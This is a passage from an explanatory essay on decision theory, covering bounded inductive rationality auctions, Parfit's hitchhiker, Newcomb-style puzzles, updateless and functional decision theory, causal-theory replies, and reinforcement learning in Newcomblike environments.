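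The same thing can happen within a single agent that combines several hypotheses about the world. If one hypothesis predicts that an action will be disastrous, the agent may never take that action and so never test the prediction. *FixDT* calls this the untaken actions problem and suggests that an auction may be the best remedy.

### Paying for a test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe this auction. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It has a list of hypotheses, which are simple programs. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward. They call an agent rational if it meets two requirements:

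- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

An agent could meet the first requirement simply by expecting little from every option. The second requirement rules this out, because the agent has to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting better results than the agent expects.

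Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction before each decision:

1. Each hypothesis has an account. It bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. Each one's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

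Suppose the entrant's payoffs in the entry game are rescaled to 0 for a fight, 0.5 for staying out and 1 for sharing. Hypothesis 1 recommends staying out and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends entering and promises 1. In one version of the scheme, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. If staying out wins the tie in the first round, when both accounts are empty, hypothesis 2 has 0.52 after four rounds. This is enough to outbid hypothesis 1, so the entrant enters in round 5.

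If the incumbent shares, hypothesis 2 receives 1, which lets it bid the full 1 and win every round from then on, so the entrant escapes its self-confirming mistake. If the incumbent fights, hypothesis 2 loses its money and has to save up again. Against an incumbent that always fights, the entrant would next enter in rounds 34, 249 and 1,837, so it would enter four times in total in the first 10,000 rounds.

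A hypothesis can no longer block an option by predicting disaster from it. If it promises 0 from entering, it loses the auction and has no effect on the other bids. It could try to keep the entrant out by promising 1 from staying out, but it would then pay more than the 0.5 it receives each time it won, and would soon have too little money to outbid hypothesis 2. A hypothesis therefore has to pay to influence the decision, whereas in a futarchy the bettor gets his money back.

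The scheme also handles the five-and-ten problem, provided the agent faces it repeatedly. If the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts a reward of 1 will always be correct. The agent can reject it only a limited number of times, so it must end up taking the $10 in nearly every round. It never works out what an untaken action would have yielded, and Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave such rewards undefined. One of their reasons is a puzzle in which one option yields 0.5 and the other yields 1 only if the agent chooses the first. An agent that knew the value of both options in advance would contradict itself, but theirs learns to take the 0.5.

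### What testing costs

These guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't help an agent with a decision it will face only once, such as the visitor's in the storm. The agent also has to do more computation than any class of hypotheses it covers this way, and it aims only at the reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

The tests may not show what would normally happen, either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the proof, an agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting only in rounds when the other agent defects too. The agent earns less than the hypothesis predicted, so it goes back to cooperating. It would have earned more by defecting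 against a cooperator, but it never tests that. The result is good for both agents here, but an entrant could be misled in the same way if it entered only when the incumbent would fight.

The most serious problem with testing is that it sometimes puts the agent in the situations that successful agents avoid. An entrant that tries the market four times in 10,000 rounds loses 4 in the original payoffs, which is little compared with the chance of earning 1 in every round. But a walker who tested the pass four times in a storm, with the 50% injury rate of those who pressed on, would have a 94% chance of getting hurt at least once. The theory assumes that a bad round does no damage to later ones. Garrabrant similarly points out that programs that explore have no reset button, so they will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting themselves off. He suggests that a program could learn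 by exploring simulated worlds, but this works only if the real environment doesn't react to what the program does in the simulations.

Information from others can make some tests unnecessary. The visitor can use the records of the 94 walkers who met the storm and failed, just as the bean players could learn about beans they hadn't eaten. The entrant can study the incumbent's finances and see that a fight would leave the incumbent 2 worse off than sharing would. Entering would still be a mistake if the incumbent had already committed itself to fighting.

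## Choosing a policy before the situation arises

Sometimes an agent gets into a situation, or never reaches it, because someone else predicts what she would do there. The valley walkers' plans for a storm had no effect on their walk, since nobody on the road knew or cared about those plans. But if someone does know an agent's policy, a part of it that she never uses can determine whether she lives or dies.

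### The hitchhiker in the desert

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert without money. A driver who is good at reading people stops. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. Once they arrive, he cannot make her pay. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time.

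Suppose that 1,000 hitchhikers would pay and another 1,000 would refuse:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the city | 990 | 10 |
| Stay in the desert and get nothing | 10 | 990 |
| Result for each person in the city | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 989,010 | 10,000 |

The ten refusers are the richest people in the city, so a hitchhiker who copies the richest person ever to stand at that cash machine will refuse to pay. She will pay if she copies the policy with the best average.

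Paying is the better policy even if the driver is much less perceptive. If he predicts correctly with probability p, payers average p × 999,000 and refusers average (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Payers do better when:

p > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%

The driver therefore only has to be right slightly more than half the time. If he charged $500,000, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

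Refusing looks good in the city partly because the failures can't be seen there, just as Denrell's observers of business couldn't see the firms that had closed. But those firms had used the risky practice, so a complete record of its results would include them. The 990 refusers in the desert never reached the cash machine, so even a complete record of what happens there would favour refusing.

Success conditioning can lead the hitchhiker to pay or refuse, depending on whether she chooses a whole policy in the desert or a single action at the cash machine. If she chooses a policy in the desert, one round of conditioning on rescue raises the probability that she is a payer from 50% to 99%. If she instead conditions at the cash machine, counting $1,000,000 as full success and $999,000 as 99.9% of it, each round multiplies the odds on refusing by 1/0.999. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 in favour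 of paying, she becomes more likely to refuse than pay after about 4,600 rounds. If the driver can tell whether she will pay, her chance of rescue falls from 98% to 50% over those rounds. Russo's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that changing the policy doesn't change how the world responds.

### Visible boxes and a lost coin toss

The hitchhiker's problem resembles an older puzzle, *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer.

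In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and each person's choice doesn't depend on what she sees. People who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet someone who sees that the second box is full knows that leaving the other box will cost her $1,000.

In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails, and he asks for the money. If his predictions are 99% accurate, people who would pay average $4,900 over both results of the toss, and people who would refuse average $50. The hitchhiker was rescued because of the kind of person she is, but this agent has already lost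 the toss and would be paying for a prize she will never get.

If success means getting the $10,000, no successful agent has faced the request, because the coin landed heads for all of them. The frequency with which successful agents paid is therefore undefined (0/0). But if payers and refusers are equally common, 99% of the winners would have paid if asked. Success here is good evidence of a disposition the winners never showed, because the predictor checked for it, whereas a valley walker's safe arrival was no evidence of what she would do in a storm.

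Garrabrant's program, which copies what it predicts it did if it won, fails all three of these problems, according to the online discussion that produced the example of the rent and the lottery numbers. The program takes account of what it observes before it chooses. Once it is in the city and sees that it has been rescued, it does best by keeping the money. For the same reason, it does best by taking both visible boxes and by refusing to pay for a lost toss. In the original Newcomb's problem, it takes one box only if the prediction contains information about its move that it lacks, so a predictor with 99.9% accuracy isn't enough if the program predicts its own move more accurately.

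### Doing what you would have wanted to commit to

One way to get the better averages is to choose a policy as if nothing had happened yet, and then stick to it. In *updateless decision theory*, the agent gives each policy a value:

value of a policy = sum over outcomes of P₀(outcome, if she has that policy) × U(outcome)

P₀ stands for her probabilities before she observed anything, and U for utility. She finds the policy with the highest value and does what it specifies for her present situation. She uses what she has seen to identify which part of the policy applies, but not to recalculate the values. A hitchhiker who reasons this way pays in the city, takes only one of the transparent boxes and hands over the $100.

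*Cheating Death in Damascus* credits updateless decision theory to Dai (2009) and describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the newer theory with two calculators. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A good predictor likewise contains a working model of how the agent decides. The agent should therefore ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and treat the output of the predictor's model as part of her choice.

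This does not mean she should do whatever successful people do. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal cancer. Smoking is harmless there, and only 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. Non-smokers live longer on average, but anyone who gives up smoking to be like them loses the pleasure and gains nothing. The lesion's effects do not depend on a model of her decision, so she can smoke under functional decision theory.

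The two cases differ in whether the agent would accept a device that forced her choice. Before the driver arrives, even someone who plans to refuse would accept a device that forced her to pay, because it would get her to the city. The smoker would turn down one that stopped her from smoking, because it would not affect the lesion.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a causal version of policy choice that also ignores observations, and defends this apparent drawback as a virtue for an agent who needs to give reliable assurances. The hitchhiker is such an agent. If seeing the city would change her mind about paying, her promise in the desert is worthless, and a perceptive driver will know that.

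### Testing theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends the general idea that we should judge decision theories by how well the people who use them do. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing, controls for the rest and looks at the result. If we change only the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead change the agent's theory and let the predictor respond, agents whose theory favours taking one box do far better. Greene argues that, for someone who cares about causes, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments to run.

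He prefers to vary the theory. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle. His experiments therefore assume accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and exclude cases that reward or punish people for the theory itself. If a demon killed everyone who used a certain theory, we would learn no more about the theory than we would about a drug from a trial in which someone poisoned every patient who took it.

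Greene finds that earlier attempts to build such a theory have gaps:

- David Gauthier has the agent follow a plan that was best at some earlier time, without specifying which time.
- Edward McClennen has her follow plans that she actually resolved to follow. This doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor after he has made his prediction.
- Christopher Meacham has her follow the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. At that point she doesn't know whether the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, committing to one box is worthwhile if the chance that it is still to come exceeds about 0.1%, but Greene doubts that she can have a definite probability for this.

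He thinks functional decision theory might solve this last problem, since it doesn't depend on when the prediction happens. He also suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment. If so, the most successful policy may depend on which predictors an agent expects to meet.

### The view from the city

A causal decision theorist can accept all these averages and still refuse to pay. The driver made his decision in the desert, and nothing the hitchhiker does in the city can change it. Paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Among hitchhikers who reach the city, each refuser is $1,000 better off than each payer. Payers have a higher average because they reach the city more often, which shows that the driver rewarded their disposition to pay but not that paying is rational.

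The causal theorist can also agree that the disposition is worth having. Becoming a payer before the driver arrives raises a refuser's expected result by $979,010, so she should do it if she can. But becoming a payer is a separate act from paying, with different consequences. Greene reads some well-known defenders of causal decision theory as holding only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. He says they should then admit that rational people end up poorer in such cases.

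Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it isn't clear who does better, because people with different dispositions face different problems. The answer depends on whether we compare their results within a problem or over a lifetime. He gives the example of someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no risk of being blackmailed again. Under functional decision theory, she should not pay, since people who wouldn't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

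Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that problems like Newcomb's reward irrationality. They accept that someone could invent a problem that rewards people for picking the alphabetically first option, and that this would be no argument for picking options alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, however they reach that decision, and anyone can take one box. Calling that choice irrational assumes what the causal theorist needs to prove. The reply removes one objection, but it doesn't show that the hitchhiker should pay, because a causal theorist can still ask what she gains by paying now. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

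In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for an answer that a causal theorist could accept. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains her 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average. She needs only about a 0.1% chance of being a simulation for taking one box to be worthwhile. The same reasoning could lead the hitchhiker to pay, if she thinks that the city may exist only in the driver's forecast.

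Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that is best in advance is among those that causal decision theory allows. One condition is that the prediction must not jump suddenly when the agent's policy changes slightly. They also suggest that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction of herself even if nobody runs a simulation of her. This suggestion is harder to accept when the driver who predicts her behavior has only glanced at her face.

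Schwarz's own answer is to change what the agent cares about. A hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000 has an ordinary causal reason to pay. A proud victim who would rather face ruin than submit has a reason to refuse a blackmailer. Such people get most of the practical benefits of functional decision theory without accepting it. They would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. This seems a good explanation of why honest people do well among perceptive neighbours. It also affects whom to copy, because someone who doesn't share the payers' guilt can imitate their payment but would not be acting for their reason.

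Functional decision theory also has problems. Schwarz describes a man who is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he values existing. He therefore has children and is miserable, even though his decision can't affect whether he was born. If he had used causal decision theory, he would have had no children and been happier.

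The theory also requires the agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output than it does. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. A plain "if ... then" statement fails for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem.

### Learning in a world that responds

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that a common kind of learning program often can't avoid these disputes by trying both policies and keeping the one that works. The program estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the program takes is the best one available, given that it has that policy.

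In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the program takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the second box with probability x. That box is worth 10 when full, and the other is always worth 5. On average, taking one box earns 10x and taking both earns 10x + 5, so the program always finds that taking both is better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5x on average, so as the program learns to take both boxes, its average reward falls from as much as 10 to 5. By the same reasoning, a program in the hitchhiker's place would learn to refuse to pay, and would then be left in the desert on nearly every trip.

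A program that stops experimenting can keep the better policy. If it always takes one box and never tries taking both, it never learns that taking both would earn more. Learning this would make it poorer, even though it is true. In the entry game, by contrast, too little testing kept an entrant out of a profitable market.

Bell and colleagues give the example of engineers who test a self-driving car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, while other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may well perform better in this test. But once many of these cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, people start cutting in front of them. The test measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, which differs from the effect of being known as a careful driver.

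This kind of learning can find the best policy. In one puzzle, Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Suppose that meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, meeting him in Aleppo 5 and escaping him 10. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and it is also ratifiable. Programs that reduced their experimenting slowly enough reliably found it. Bell and colleagues prove that in other problems some programs never settle on any policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds, their programs kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals.

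Bell and colleagues also mention earlier work on programs that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. These programs typically settle on the policy with the highest average reward. In the hitchhiker's case, such a program would compare an average of 989,010 for paying with 10,000 for refusing, and learn to pay. But it would need many trips to learn this, and a person who tried refusing just once would have a 99% chance of being left to die.

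### Situations that nobody planned for

The hitchhiker could work out the best policy without any trials because she knew about the driver, the price and the city. But a policy of paying the driver $1,000 from the cash machine doesn't cover what to do if the machine is broken. In theory, a policy specifies an action for every situation, but no one can write out such a policy. With two possible actions in each of 100 situations, there are about 10³⁰ policies to compare, and they still cover only the situations she has thought of.

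An updateless agent could ask what she would have committed to if she had thought of the new situation beforehand, but to answer she needs the probabilities she would have assigned then. Suppose a stranger tells her that he has tossed a coin, that she has lost, and that she should pay him $100. He may be an honest predictor with 99% accuracy, or a fraud who tells everyone that they have lost. A policy of paying gains $4,850 on average if he is honest and loses $100 if he is a fraud, so she should pay only if she would have put the chance of honesty above about 2%. If the idea of such a stranger is new to her, she has no earlier probability to consult, and any estimate she makes now may be influenced by his request for money.

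Another approach, raised in recent online discussion of theories of agency, is to settle in advance on a procedure for making decisions instead of on the decisions themselves. It mainly applies to groups, or to one person with conflicting goals. Suppose Alice and Bob must share a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice values the chocolate at 8 and the vanilla at 2, while Bob values each at 5. They agree that Alice will cut the cake and Bob will choose a piece. If she cuts both flavours in half, each gets a piece worth 5. Someone who knew both their tastes could have planned a better division, giving Alice seven-eighths of the chocolate, worth 7 to her, and Bob the rest of the cake, worth about 5.6 to him.

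But that plan is useless if the next cake is strawberry, whereas cutting and choosing still works. We can trust it with a new cake because the proof that it works doesn't depend on the flavour. Alice can make two pieces that she values equally, so she gets half the value whichever piece Bob leaves, and Bob can take a piece worth at least half to him. Neither has to trust the other to be fair. The proof also shows where the procedure will fail. If they have to divide a diamond, Alice can't cut it into two pieces of equal value, and Bob will take the whole thing.

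Most procedures for living have no such proof, so people must rely on an explanation of why the procedure worked. The 990 payers who reached the city may have been following any of several rules, such as keeping their promises, giving drivers whatever they ask for, or handing $1,000 to anyone who requests it. All three rules lead to paying the driver $1,000 at the cash machine, but they can lead to different actions if the machine is broken, the driver demands $5,000, or a passer-by also asks for money. A hitchhiker who keeps her promises and had promised $1,000 will look for another machine if the first is broken, but she won't pay the extra $4,000 if the driver demands it.

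She could not learn which rule to adopt from more records of payers, but she might by thinking about how drivers would respond to each rule. A driver who can predict that she will give him whatever he asks for has reason to ask for more. If he can predict that she will pay what she promised, he has a reason to rescue her at the agreed price. The same reason applies to a rescue by boat in a flood, or to any other rescue she hasn't imagined, provided the rescuer can predict what she will do. If he can't, her disposition to pay does not affect whether he rescues her, and the 990 payers' success gives her no reason to expect the same result.
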